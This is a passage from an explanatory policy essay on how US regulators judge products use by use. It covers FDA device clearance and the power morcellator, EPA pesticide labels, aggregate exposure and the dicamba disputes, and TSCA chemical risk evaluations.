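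A maker shows equivalence in a pre-market notification called a 510(k), after a section of the statute. The Institute of Medicine's *The 510(k) Clearance Process* (2011) sets out the test that Congress wrote into law in 1990. The new device must have the same intended use and technological characteristics as an earlier device, called its predicate. A device with significantly different characteristics can still qualify if the maker shows that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and the differences do not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The FDA can demand clinical data as evidence, but often does not.

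A novel device has no predicate, so by default it needs approval even if it poses little risk. Since 1997, makers have been able to ask the FDA to put such a device in class I or II instead, a route known as De Novo classification. The maker must show that the controls for that class provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Once the FDA agrees, later devices can use the new one as their predicate.

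The consultancy Emergo by UL searched the FDA's databases for the number of devices that took each route in 2025.

| Route | Usual device | What the maker must show | Authorised in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-market approval | High risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | 41, plus 2,210 supplements to earlier approvals |
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate risk, with a predicate | Substantial equivalence to the predicate | 3,238 |
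| De Novo classification | Low or moderate risk, without a predicate | That class I or II controls are sufficient | 27 |

The year before, De Novo grants had outnumbered original approvals 47 to 33, according to MedDeviceGuide, a trade site. Most devices take none of these routes. Of about 50,000 that makers listed with the FDA between 2003 and 2007, 67% were exempt from review, 31% had come through a 510(k) and 1% through approval.

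Congress did not plan for the 510(k) to become so important. Hutt says its drafters meant it as a reporting duty, so that the FDA would know what was on the market and could set priorities. FDA Law Blog's *The Medical Device Amendments of 1976* (2013) likewise describes an expectation that it would be minor and temporary. But approvals were slow. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each approval application and 20 on each 510(k), according to figures the Supreme Court took from a 1987 hearing. By 1983, nearly 1,000 of the roughly 1,100 class III devices introduced since the amendments had avoided the approval process by showing equivalence.

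### When a specific use becomes a new use

A 510(k) device must have the same intended use as its predicate, so clearance can depend on how broadly the FDA reads that use. The maker of a laser already cleared to cut soft tissue, for example, might argue that reshaping the eye to correct short sight is only one way of cutting soft tissue. In 1997 Congress told the agency to explain how it decides such cases, and the agency did so in its *Guidance for Industry on General/Specific Intended Use* (1998).

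The guidance ranks claims by how specific they are. For a device that treats patients, the most general claim names only a function, such as cutting. More specific claims name a type of tissue, then an organ or organ system, then a disease or group of patients, such as people whose cancer has spread to the liver. The most specific claim is about the patient's outcome, for example that using the device with chemotherapy produces more lasting remissions.

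Claims about diagnostic devices can be ranked similarly, from general to specific. A maker might claim only that a machine produces an image, or add that it images the brain or is suitable for children. A more specific claim is that the machine can be used for a particular clinical purpose, such as screening, and the most specific is that using it has a benefit, such as fewer deaths from breast cancer.

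A more specific claim covers fewer situations but usually needs more evidence. Testers can look at the cut to judge whether a device cuts tissue, but they have to follow patients to learn whether the cutting helps them live longer.

The FDA considers seven matters when it decides whether a specific use still falls within a general one:

- **Risk:** whether the specific use brings dangers that the general use normally does not.
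- **Public health:** whether it would affect many more people, or affect them more seriously.
- **Existing knowledge:** whether published research and practice guidelines treat it as part of the general use.
- **Endpoints:** whether the measurements that showed the device worked in general also show that it works here.
- **Tool or treatment:** whether a doctor uses the device to carry out a task, as with a scalpel, or the device is itself the treatment, as with a machine that breaks up kidney stones with shock waves.
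- **Other products:** whether the specific use is safe and effective only with an additional product.
- **Design changes:** whether the maker has adapted the device in ways that make it less suitable for its other uses.

Reviewers do not add these factors up into a score. The agency refused to treat the laser for correcting short sight as equivalent to a tissue-cutting laser because millions of people have short sight and the laser could damage the sight of some of them, and because tests of cutting do not measure how well a patient sees afterwards. It cleared a skin-resurfacing laser for removing wrinkles because the two uses and their endpoints were almost the same.

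The FDA can treat two uses of the same ultrasound scanner differently. It cleared a general soft-tissue scanner to distinguish small parts such as tendons and nerves, which it considered just more anatomical detail. It would not clear one on the same basis to help tell harmless breast lumps from cancerous ones, because a false negative could lead a woman to postpone a biopsy.

Surgical suction pumps are a harder case. Hospitals used them to clear tissue and fluid during operations, and when makers wanted to sell them for removing fat to reshape the body, the FDA required approval for the new use. The mechanism was the same, but suction had become the purpose of the operation instead of an aid to it. The patients were healthy, and removing large amounts of fat might alter their metabolism or leave their skin permanently sagging.

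For condoms, however, the agency accepted a general claim of preventing sexually transmitted disease as the predicate for a claim about HIV, a virus unknown in 1976. It was concerned about how much evidence of effectiveness was available, but condoms had a good safety record, would block HIV the same way as other infections, and could do great good.

The guidance's examples include a disproportionate number of refusals, and the FDA notes that it clears the vast majority of applications to add a specific use. The larger weakness is that the maker chooses what to claim. A company that claims only that its device cuts soft tissue does not have to run a cancer trial, even if surgeons mostly use the device on cancer. Such a use would normally be off-label for a drug, but a broad device label may already cover it.

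### The power morcellator

A laparoscopic power morcellator cuts tissue inside the body into pieces small enough to remove through an incision about 2 cm long. The FDA began clearing these devices through the 510(k) route in the early 1990s. Gynaecologists used them to remove the womb or fibroids, which are non-cancerous growths in the womb. These operations carry less risk of infection than open surgery, and patients recover sooner.

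But some apparent fibroids are uterine sarcomas, a type of cancer, and doctors cannot reliably tell the two apart before surgery. A morcellator can scatter pieces of a hidden sarcoma through the abdomen. In April 2014 the FDA estimated that about 1 in 350 women having surgery for fibroids, or about 29 in 10,000, had a hidden sarcoma, as The ASCO Post's *FDA Discourages Use of Laparoscopic Power Morcellation for Removal of Uterus* reported. Doctors had previously put the figure as low as 1 in 10,000, according to the FDA's advice page, *Laparoscopic Power Morcellators*.

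If a maker had asked before 2014 to add fibroid surgery to the label of a morcellator cleared for cutting soft tissue, most of the seven criteria would have favoured clearance without a new trial. The morcellator was a tool, its design was the same, and surgeons did not think they needed another product to use it safely. Success meant getting the tissue out, as in any other operation with the device. Gynaecologists already regarded the use as routine, and the known risk of spreading cancer was tiny. Other criteria would have counted against clearance, because fibroids are a particular disease and are so common that a mistake would affect many patients.

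By the end of 2014 the same criteria favored classifying fibroid surgery as a specific use, although the device had not changed. The surgery carried a danger that cutting healthy or visibly diseased tissue does not. The relevant endpoint was now survival without cancer, and doctors could no longer treat the surgery as an ordinary case of cutting. The FDA later recommended a containment bag, so the use also needed an additional product. Regulators can use the criteria to separate a dangerous use from a safe one only if somebody already knows about the danger.

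A small trial would probably not have revealed the risk. If 1 woman in 350 has a hidden sarcoma, a trial of 100 women has about a 75% chance of including none. By the rule of three, testers would need about 1,050 patients to have a 95% chance of including at least one. They would then have to follow these patients long enough to see whether the cancer returned, and compare them with women who had a different operation.

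In November 2014 the FDA warned against using morcellators to remove fibroids or the womb in "the vast majority of women". It also recommended that makers add a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, and two contraindications, or situations in which a product should not be used. Pharmacy Times reported that one ruled out use on tissue with known or suspected cancer. The other ruled out use in fibroid surgery on women who were near or past menopause, or whose tissue a surgeon could remove whole through the vagina or a small incision.

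Some campaigners wanted a complete ban on power morcellators, but some healthcare providers objected, according to RAPS's *FDA Puts Major Restrictions on Power Morcellators*. The FDA left the device on sale. Johnson (2014), in *FDA strengthens warning on device linked to cancer*, quotes FDA official William Maisel as saying it might still suit a small number of women who needed fibroids removed but wanted to keep the womb. As with surgical mesh, the FDA judged each use separately. The mesh order stopped sales, whereas surgeons can disregard a contraindication.

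A reassessment by the FDA (2017) confirmed the concerns. The agency now estimates that between 1 in 225 and 1 in 580 women having fibroid surgery have a hidden sarcoma. Studies have found that these women live for less time without cancer after power morcellation than after manual morcellation or no morcellation, although the FDA acknowledges the studies' limitations. The agency advises against using the device for fibroids in women over 50, and recommends using it on other suitable patients only with a containment system, a bag that holds in the tissue. It authorised the first of these bags through the De Novo route, and the evidence that they work comes from non-clinical testing.

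### Products that are only partly medical devices

Some functions of a phone with a medical app are not medical. In 2016 Congress excluded certain software from the legal definition of a device, but allowed the FDA to consider how such software affects the medical functions of the same product. The FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) applies this approach to hardware too. It defines a function as a distinct purpose, so a product that stores, transfers and analyses data has three functions.

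The FDA reviews the functions of a product that need clearance or approval. It does not review other functions merely because they are in the same product. The other functions may be non-medical, medical but exempt from review, or medical and low-risk, with the agency choosing not to enforce the rules for them. If a company seeks clearance for software that analyses data and also shows trends, and the trend display is one of these low-risk functions, the clearance applies only to the analysis.

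The maker still has to check whether the other functions affect the safety or effectiveness of the reviewed one, for example by supplying its data, sharing its memory or slowing it down. If any do, the maker determines whether the effect could be harmful. It must report possible harmful effects in its application and show how it has dealt with them. It needs to report a helpful effect only if it wants to mention the benefit on the label.

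The FDA gives the example of a phone app that checks photographs of moles for skin cancer. A poor camera could lead to a wrong diagnosis, so the maker has to test whether the app works with phones' cameras and processors. The agency examines the results of those tests but does not review the phone or its camera. If a later change to another function could significantly affect the reviewed one, the maker may need a new clearance.

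The FDA advises makers to keep functions as separate as possible, each with its own code and data, so that a reviewer can judge one without the others. This is harder in a device built on generative AI, where one model may perform several functions. The agency acknowledges that a product it has cleared may include functions it has never assessed, and it intends to say so in the public summary of its decision. The policy protects the reviewed function from interference by the others but does much less for users harmed directly by an unreviewed function.

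### Does equivalence require enough testing?

In 2011 an Institute of Medicine committee, which the FDA had asked to review the 510(k) process, recommended replacing it. Its *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2011) argues that a finding of equivalence generally shows only that a device is as safe and effective as its predicate. That predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, in a chain going back to 1976. Nobody had systematically assessed the individual devices at the start of these chains, and the FDA's records were too poor to trace the links. Vaginal mesh reached the market this way, with older surgical mesh as its predicate.

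The predicate system has other weaknesses. A maker can choose an outdated predicate unless the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded. Some applications cited one predicate for its intended use and another for its technology. In an internal FDA analysis, devices whose makers had cited more than five predicates had more reports of harm on average. New technology rarely prevented clearance. About 15% of class II and III applications decided in fiscal years 2005 to 2007 involved new technological characteristics, and the FDA found 99.5% of those devices equivalent.

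The committee also criticised the process for not distinguishing devices cleared as tools from those cleared for specific clinical uses. The 1998 guidance lists "tool or treatment" among its criteria, but reviewers consider this criterion only when a maker asks for a more specific claim.

Critics often cite Zuckerman and colleagues' study of high-risk recalls. HMP Global Learning Network reports that of 113 devices recalled because they could cause serious harm or death, 71% had come through the 510(k) process and 19% through approval. These shares are weak evidence of which route is safer, because far more devices use the 510(k). Relative to the number of devices on each route in 2003 to 2007, approved devices had several times as many serious recalls. Approved devices are riskier by nature, so this higher rate does not count against approval. The recalls do show that at least 80 devices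 capable of severe harm came through the 510(k), a route meant for moderate risks.

The FDA rejected the committee's main recommendation within minutes of its publication. According to *IOM Device Report Gets Strong Response* (2011), Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the device centre, said the agency was open to improving the 510(k) process but thought Congress should keep it. Tarver defends the combination of routes as a way to match review to risk and give patients timely access, and says the system has brought tens of thousands of devices to market. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, a law journal article, goes further, arguing that critics wrongly treat full approval as the norm.

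The committee's findings partly support the defenders. It did not believe that unsafe devices had caused a public health crisis, and it accepted that long clinical use provides some confidence in older devices. But it found the data on harm after sale too poor to show how safe cleared devices were, so the absence of a visible crisis is weak evidence. The morcellator, for example, had been in use for about two decades before the FDA warned about it.

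Injured patients can sue over a cleared device more easily than over an approved one. Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery in 1990 when her pacemaker failed, probably because of a defective lead. The FDA had cleared the lead in 1982, within about two months of the maker's notification, and had told the maker that clearance was not an endorsement of the lead's safety. In 1996 the Supreme Court allowed her lawsuit to go ahead. The Supreme Court (2008) held that pre-market approval blocks most such claims, because a jury would be second-guessing a safety judgement that the FDA had made.

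## Pesticides: every use registered and exposures added together

In the United States, a company must list on a pesticide's label each crop or place where the product may be used. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must approve that label, and anyone who uses the product elsewhere breaks federal law. Since 1996 the agency has also had to add up people's exposure from all of a pesticide's uses, so it can reject a new use that looks harmless by itself because of the exposure from existing uses.

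### From fraud to unreasonable risk

Farmers were killing insects with arsenic compounds such as Paris green, which some sellers diluted or mislabelled. The Insecticide Act of 1910 addressed this fraud by banning adulterated and misbranded insecticides and fungicides, but, like the drug law of 1906, it required no tests before sale.

In 1947, as DDT and other synthetic chemicals came into wide use, Congress replaced it with the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA). The new law required makers to register a product with the Department of Agriculture before selling it across state lines. But the department had little power to refuse. A maker whose product it rejected could demand registration "under protest" and keep selling while the government tried to prove a violation. Congress ended registration under protest in 1964.

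The EPA took over registration in 1970, and two years later Congress rewrote the statute. The agency may now register a pesticide only if it will not cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". The act defines these as unreasonable risks to people or the environment, taking into account the costs and benefits of using the pesticide. A fairly dangerous product can qualify if growers gain enough from it. It must also pass this test when used the way people commonly use it, so a maker cannot rely on directions that most farmers will ignore.

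### Evidence by use pattern

An applicant submits the product's formula, a proposed label, and studies of its toxicity, its residues and its behaviour in soil, water and air. *How To Use Data Tables* (eCFR) sorts uses into 12 patterns, including terrestrial food crops, greenhouse food crops, forestry and indoor nonfood use. For every pattern the label would cover, the applicant looks up whether each study is required, conditionally required or not required. The EPA can change the data requirements for a particular product, and the applicant has to show that the product meets the legal standard.

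Some of the residue studies listed in eCFR's *Residue Chemistry* vary with the use as follows.

| Residue study | Outdoor food or feed crop | Aquatic food crop | Indoor food use | Home garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field trials on the crop | Required | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| Drinking water | Not required | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Fish | Not required | Required | Not required | Not required |
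| Crops watered from a treated source | Not required | Conditional | Not required | Not required |
| Places that handle food | Not required | Not required | Conditional | Not required |

Which residue studies the EPA requires depends on how a residue could reach people. A home-garden product needs crop trials only if the EPA has not approved the matching farm use, or if using the product as directed would leave more residue than farming does. If a farmer might foreseeably plant another food crop on treated ground, the applicant has to study what that crop takes up. Tobacco counts as a nonfood crop but still needs residue trials, and if residues are high, the agency may ask what they turn into when burned.

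The required toxicity tests also depend on a pesticide's use. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Toxicology data requirements table* (2014) requires tests for immediate poisoning, birth defects and genetic damage for both food and nonfood pesticides. Pesticides for food crops also need long-term feeding and cancer studies in rodents. Nonfood products need these studies only if their use is likely to expose people over much of their lives. However, a 90-day skin exposure test is standard for nonfood products and conditional for food ones.

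Pesticide makers have to test whether their products work, but the EPA has mostly waived the requirement to submit the results. They must still submit results for products that control disease-causing microbes, which users cannot see, or animals that may spread disease, such as rats. A farmer can see whether a weedkiller worked, but a doctor often cannot tell whether a patient would have recovered without a drug.

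Most of the toxicity tests use the active ingredient, so their results do not depend on the crop. To add a crop, a company can usually reuse these studies and supply new evidence on residues and exposure. This keeps down the cost of judging uses separately, although the company may need further toxicity tests if it moves from a nonfood use to a food use.

### The label as law

Since 1972 it has been illegal to use a registered pesticide in a way inconsistent with its label. A farmer may not spray a weedkiller on an unlisted crop, even one very similar to a listed crop, whereas a doctor may prescribe a drug off-label. Part of the justification is that a spray reaches neighbours, farmworkers and consumers who had no say in the farmer's choice.

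The rule is less strict about pests. Under amendments from 1978, a farmer may generally use less than the stated dose, or target a pest not listed on the label, as long as the crop is listed and the label does not forbid doing so. This makes sense for safety because exposure depends mainly on where the product goes and how much the farmer applies. If the product fails against an unlisted pest, the farmer bears most of the loss.

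The EPA can restrict who uses riskier products. Only certified applicators, or in many cases people they directly supervise, may apply a restricted-use pesticide. This allows the agency to permit uses that would be too dangerous if untrained people applied the product, although certification does not guarantee that the applicator will follow the directions.

An approved label also limits the claims injured people can bring against the maker. A Missouri jury awarded John Durnell about $1.25 million after he developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma, which he blamed on about twenty years of using the weedkiller Roundup. He argued that Monsanto should have warned of a cancer risk. The EPA had concluded that glyphosate, the active ingredient, was unlikely to cause cancer, and had approved labels without such a warning. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held 7–2 that states cannot require warnings "in addition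 to or different from" those the EPA has approved (National Law Review, *Unpacking the Consequences of the Decision in Monsanto Company v. Durnell*, 2026). Justice Jackson objected in dissent that the majority had written the statute's continuing ban on misbranding out of the law (quoted in Common Dreams, *'Trump's Name Written All Over It'*). Pesticide registration now protects makers from many warning claims, much as pre-market approval protects device makers.

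### Crops too small to pay for tests

A company can recover the cost of residue trials from soybean growers, but probably not from parsnip growers. Congress recognised this in 1996 by defining "minor uses", which include use on any crop grown on no more than 300,000 acres in the United States and other uses too small to repay the cost of registration. For every three minor uses a company adds, it can keep competitors from relying on its data for another year, up to three extra years.

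Public money pays for many of the remaining tests. Since 1963 the IR-4 Project, which the Department of Agriculture runs with state universities, has carried out residue trials for minor crops and asked regulators to set legal residue limits (tolerances). The manufacturer still has to agree to put the crop on its label, and it may refuse because a lawsuit over one damaged orchard could cost more than the extra sales would bring.

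Grouping crops avoids further trials. An EPA index (2014) lists carrots, cassava and celeriac as separate sites but puts them all in one group, root and tuber vegetables. Trials on a few representative crops can support a tolerance for the whole group. As with pembrolizumab and the 14 less common cancers, this works only if the members are alike in the relevant way, which for crops is how much residue they retain.

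If a pest outbreak must be treated before a pesticide can be registered for that use, the EPA can grant a state a temporary exemption. Growers of minor crops have a strong reason to press for this help because they cannot lawfully use the product without it. Doctors, by contrast, can keep prescribing trazodone for insomnia without a new trial, so there is much less pressure to run one.

### Adding exposures together

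Since the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, the EPA has had to find, when it sets a tolerance, a reasonable certainty that no harm will result from "aggregate exposure", which covers residues in food and drinking water and contact with the pesticide around the home. It excludes exposure at work, which the agency judges separately under FIFRA. The EPA must also consider other pesticides that harm the body in the same way, so several substances may have to share one limit. With narrow exceptions, the benefit to farmers cannot justify exceeding that limit.

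To set the acceptable dose, the agency usually starts with the highest dose that caused no harm in animal studies. It divides this by 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. The 1996 act adds another factor of 10 to protect infants and children, unless reliable data show that a different factor would be safe.

Suppose a pesticide has an acceptable daily dose of 0.010 mg per kilogram of body weight, and its maker wants to register it for another crop. All the figures here are invented.

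| Source of exposure | Daily dose (mg/kg) |
|---|---|
| Food from existing crops | 0.005 |
| Drinking water | 0.002 |
| Use around the home | 0.002 |
| **Existing total** | **0.009** |
| Proposed crop | 0.0015 |
| **New total** | **0.0105** |

The proposed crop would account for only 15% of the acceptable dose, so a regulator looking at it alone would see no problem. Together with the existing uses, however, it brings the total to 5% over the limit. The maker could give up the home use, which would reduce the total to 0.0085. If the crop had been on the label first and the home use had been added later, the home use would have pushed the total over the limit, although the danger from each use would have been the same.

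The maker could also pay for better data. A first estimate may assume that every treated crop carries the maximum legal residue. If that estimate suggests a worrying risk, eCFR provides for studies of how washing and cooking affect residues, and of the residues in food on sale in shops. If such studies cut the estimate for existing crops from 0.005 to 0.004, the new total would be 0.0095 and the new crop would fit within the limit. These studies partly answer the objection that adding up cautious estimates exaggerates the total because few people receive the highest dose from every source at once.

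The makers of chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that affects the nervous system, agreed in 2000 to end most household uses. In 2021 the EPA revoked all food tolerances for chlorpyrifos because the total exposure from the remaining uses was too high. A federal appeals court overturned that decision in 2023, holding that the EPA should have considered keeping the uses on 11 crops. The agency had earlier identified these as crops on which chlorpyrifos might stay within the limit if other uses ended.

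### Dicamba: an old weedkiller in a new season

Adding up human doses of a pesticide does not protect a neighbour's peach trees. Dicamba, which kills broadleaf plants by disrupting their growth hormones, has been used in the United States since the 1960s. Farmers applied it to corn, which tolerates it naturally, or used it to clear weeds before soybeans came up. According to KBIA's *An herbicide had a strange effect on this weed* (2026), it turns to vapour above about 85°F (29°C) and can then travel for miles, sometimes days after spraying.

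Monsanto engineered soybeans and cotton to survive dicamba, so that farmers could spray it "over the top" of growing crops. The company began selling the soybean seed in 2016, before it had an approved spray for the crop, and some farmers illegally used older dicamba products. Later that year, the EPA approved Monsanto's less volatile version for over-the-top spraying. Dicamba was already familiar, but farmers could now spray it over far more land and in much hotter weather. By about 2022, roughly two thirds of American soybean acreage and three quarters of cotton acreage were dicamba-tolerant, according to an EPA estimate in Audubon's *The Weedkiller Dicamba Is Poisoning Wildlife Habitat*.

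The Xerces Society, a conservation group, counts more than five million acres of crops injured after the 2016 decision. In 2021, after the EPA had tightened the label more than once, drift allegedly damaged over a million acres of soybeans that were not tolerant, according to an EPA report cited in Michigan Public's *A potent weedkiller can drift for miles, killing crops and trees* (2026). The report warned that the number of incidents was probably much higher. A million acres is a little over 1% of the national soybean crop, and injured plants do not always yield less, but the losses fell on farmers who gained nothing from the spraying. In 2020 a Missouri jury awarded $15 million in compensation to the owners of the state's largest peach farm.

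Some effects are harder to notice. KBIA reports that University of Michigan researchers exposed wood sorrel, a common weed, to low doses for two years. The plants produced more but smaller flowers, and pollinators visited them less often. It is not yet clear whether this harms the insects.

Environmental and farm groups twice persuaded courts to cancel the approval. In June 2020 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals threw out the 2018 registrations. It found that the EPA had understated the damage and ignored evidence that farmers could hardly follow the complicated label. Ahmed (2026), in *Trump administration re-approves twice-banned pesticide*, quotes the court's finding that dicamba "has torn apart the social fabric of many farming communities". The judges also considered the pressure on farmers to buy dicamba-tolerant seed only to protect their crops from their neighbours' spraying.

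The EPA approved the use again later that year, with further restrictions. On 6 February 2024 a federal court in Arizona cancelled that approval too, because the agency had not given the public the required chance to comment. This procedural ruling is not evidence that the 2020 restrictions had failed. The EPA let farmers use up existing stocks in 2024, and they went without over-the-top dicamba in 2025.

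Exactly two years after the Arizona ruling, the EPA registered three products, Stryax, Engenia and Tavium. The National Agricultural Law Center explains that the registration is conditional, meaning the EPA needs more data before it can make a full decision. The registration covers the 2026 and 2027 growing seasons and expires on 6 February 2028. Only certified applicators with annual training may use the products, and aerial spraying is illegal. Applicators must leave a 240-foot downwind buffer, which they can shrink by taking other precautions, and may spray only in winds of 3 to 10 miles an hour.

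EPA (2026) calls these the strongest protections in its history and says it found no unreasonable risk if farmers follow the label. It has doubled the required amount of an additive that reduces evaporation and banned spraying when the forecast reaches 95°F. It also notes that it halved the yearly limit, from two pounds an acre to one, but this does not reduce the amount a farmer may spray on growing crops, the use that caused the dispute. The old limit covered four applications, only two of which could be sprayed over growing crops, and the new label still allows those two at the same rate.

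Other rules are looser than before. Michigan Public reports that the EPA dropped its ban on spraying after June, when hot weather makes vapour drift more likely. Between 85°F and 95°F, farmers may still spray half of their unsprayed acres of tolerant crops in a county, and may spray more after two days. Some states are stricter. Illinois, for example, bans spraying after 20 June or above 85°F.

Growers argue that they have few other ways to control Palmer amaranth, a weed that has become resistant to glyphosate and can grow three inches a day. Kevin Johnson, an Illinois farmer and soybean association official, says his family coordinates seed choices with neighbours to avoid damage, and that dicamba helps farmers who protect their soil by not ploughing. The EPA has also cited the value of the crops, more than $57 billion a year for soybeans, according to The New Lede's *US EPA reapproves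 the controversial herbicide dicamba*. That figure is a poor measure of dicamba's benefit, since most of the harvest would exist without it.

Opponents say that each new label was supposed to stop the drift and none has. They also question the EPA's independence. Records released in the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump EPA Encouraged Dicamba-Maker Bayer to Recommend How Its Controversial, Drift-Prone Pesticide* (2026) indicate that the EPA offered Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, a choice of restrictions in May 2025, and that the final rules closely resembled those the company picked. This weakens the agency's claim to have based the restrictions purely on the science, but it does not prove that they are inadequate, since regulators routinely discuss labels with applicants.

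The groups that won in 2020 and 2024 have challenged the new registration in the Ninth Circuit. If the registration survives, the EPA plans to review incident reports and monitoring data after the 2027 season before deciding whether to continue the use. The incident reports may miss much of the damage. An Iowa horticulture specialist told Michigan Public that state inspectors can take a week to reach an injured plant, by which time the herbicide may no longer be detectable.

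## Industrial chemicals: substances sold for uses the maker cannot list

Companies make or import 30 to 40 billion pounds of 1,2-dichloroethane in the United States each year. More than 90% of it goes into PVC, which other companies turn into water mains, window frames, car interiors and blood bags, according to National Law Review's *EPA Releases Final Risk Evaluation for 1,2-Dichloroethane* (2026). The maker of a bulk chemical sells it to firms that react it, mix it or sell it on, and may never learn what the last buyer does with it. The maker can test how toxic the substance is, but the risk also depends on how much of it people breathe, swallow or touch, which the buyers largely determine.

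American pesticide law deals with multiple uses by allowing users to apply a pesticide only to the crops on its label. A similar list for a solvent would be out of date as soon as a customer found another use for the solvent. In the United States, the EPA has to find out how people use a chemical and whether those uses are safe. The European Union instead makes manufacturers and their customers share the work of assessing the uses.

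### Ninety days' notice

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 covers most chemicals that are not drugs, foods, cosmetics or pesticides. A company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before making a new substance. The notice described the substance, its expected volume and its intended uses, and included any test results the company already had. The act set no standard tests, and the company could start production if the EPA did not intervene in time.

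A company that had run no tests therefore had nothing to submit, and testing could only give the EPA a reason to object. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported that only about 15% of notices contained health or safety test data. EPA scientists mostly estimated toxicity from similar molecules. To demand tests, the agency had to go through a formal rulemaking and show either that the substance might be dangerous, which was hard to do without the tests, or that companies made a lot of it and exposure was substantial.

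Substances already on the market needed no notice, and the EPA's first inventory listed about 62,000 of them. The agency could restrict them, but in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of its ban on asbestos products because the EPA had not shown that milder measures would fail. By 2005 it had used this power against only five chemicals or groups of chemicals. Most of its few assessments of existing chemicals covered particular uses, such as paint removal. EPA's *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2025), a proposed rule, concedes that this approach "failed to inspire public confidence".

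### New uses of listed substances

When a company starts making a new substance, the EPA adds it to the inventory. Anyone may then make it for any purpose without giving notice, unless the EPA has issued a significant new use rule for it. The rule lists the uses that the agency considers new, and a company must notify the EPA before starting one of them. In deciding which uses are significant, the agency considers how they would change the volume produced and the kind, amount and duration of exposure.

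The EPA often issues new use rules for chemicals it has allowed on conditions, such as that workers wear gloves or that none of the chemical reaches rivers. An order with those conditions binds only the company that sent the original notice, while the new use rule extends them to everyone else. The EPA proposed another batch of these rules on 2 November 2026. National Law Review's *Recent Federal Developments for November 2026* (2026) explains that a company must give 90 days' notice before starting a new use and may not begin until the EPA has reviewed the use and made a decision.

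The EPA has to know about a use before it can name it in a rule, and by then the use may no longer be new. Inhance Technologies treats plastic containers with fluorine to make them more durable. In July 2020 the EPA issued a new use rule for certain PFAS, a family of very persistent chemicals, without mentioning the fluorination industry. It then learned that Inhance's process unintentionally created some of these chemicals, and in December 2023 it ordered the company to change the process or stop. The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the orders in March 2024, according to Mondaq's *EPA Exceeds Statutory Authority In PFAS Fluorination Case*. The judges held that the process was not "new" because Inhance had used it since 1983. The EPA would have to regulate it as an existing use, which takes longer and requires the agency to weigh costs.

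### What the 2016 reform changed

Congress rewrote much of TSCA in the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act of 2016. The EPA must now make a finding on a new chemical's risk before production can begin, and it is no longer enough for 90 days to pass. If the EPA finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company may start production. If the chemical may present such a risk, or the EPA has too little information to judge, the agency must impose restrictions, which can include a ban until the company supplies test results.

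A TSCA notice now works much like an application for approval, although the law still sets no standard tests. National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the EPA had slightly reduced its backlog of notices but was generally falling further behind on its statutory deadlines. It also reports that the agency's authority to charge companies fees was about to expire.

The reform also required the EPA to evaluate existing chemicals in order of priority. The agency has three to three and a half years for each evaluation, and may not consider costs at that stage. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it must restrict the chemical as far as necessary to remove that risk.

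The EPA judges both new and existing chemicals under their "conditions of use", meaning the circumstances in which a substance is intended, known or reasonably expected to be made, processed, distributed, used or disposed of. This is broader than the intended use of a medical device, because a known use of a chemical counts even if the maker did not intend it.

### One finding or many?

The reformed act requires the EPA to determine "whether a chemical substance presents an unreasonable risk" under the conditions of use. The agency has twice changed its position on whether this means making one finding for the substance or a separate finding for each use.

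The EPA's first rule, in 2017, required a finding for each use. Environmental groups sued, but in November 2019 the Ninth Circuit declined to rule on that requirement because nobody could yet tell whether the EPA would carry out its evaluations in the way the groups feared. The court did rule on the EPA's exclusion of "legacy" uses, such as asbestos insulation that remains in buildings after manufacture has stopped. It held that the insulation's continued use and eventual disposal were conditions of use, but that past disposal was not.

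The EPA evaluated its first ten chemicals use by use. One was methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers, degreasers and many other products. In 2020 the agency examined 53 uses and found an unreasonable risk in 47 of them, according to National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval*. In 2021 the Biden administration said it would instead make a single finding for a chemical where "the majority of the conditions of use warrant one determination", according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Proposes Changes to TSCA Risk Evaluation Framework Rule*. The EPA reissued most of its early findings on that basis without redoing the analysis. Every use of those chemicals went forward for possible regulation, including uses the agency had earlier cleared. A 2024 rule required a single finding for every chemical. In 2025, under President Trump, the agency proposed returning to separate findings for each use.

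Supporters of a single finding point out that the statute requires the EPA to evaluate the risk from a substance, and to regulate until the substance no longer presents that risk. They also worry that if the EPA clears one use early, it will never add up exposures as it does for pesticides, and will miss the risk to people exposed to the same chemical at work and at home.

Supporters of separate findings, including manufacturers and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in its *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, cite other parts of the text. Congress defined conditions of use as "circumstances", in the plural, and allowed the EPA to restrict a chemical for one particular use. David Vitter, a Senate sponsor of the reform, said the agency would determine whether each use in an evaluation presented an unreasonable risk. Companies also object that a single finding casts suspicion on harmless uses.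 Under Biden, the EPA answered that it could regulate only as far as necessary to remove the risk.

How much the choice matters depends on the chemical. If the 2020 figures were right, a single finding on methylene chloride was inaccurate for few uses. But Mondaq's *EPA Publishes Final Risk Evaluation For 1,3-Butadiene* reports that the EPA evaluated 30 uses of 1,3-butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, and found that 11 contributed significantly to the risk. A single finding would also apply to the other 19.

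The argument about combined exposure is a good reason to add up exposures, but it does not require a single finding. The act also lets the EPA regulate a risk that comes from a combination of activities, but it requires the agency only to explain whether it considered combined exposure. Separate findings will protect a person exposed in two ways only if the EPA chooses to add up the exposures. Even then, the total may be incomplete. Mondaq's *EPA Completes Risk Evaluation For Five Phthalates* notes that the agency's evaluations of these plastic softeners did not cover exposure from food packaging, cosmetics or medical devices, which come under other laws.

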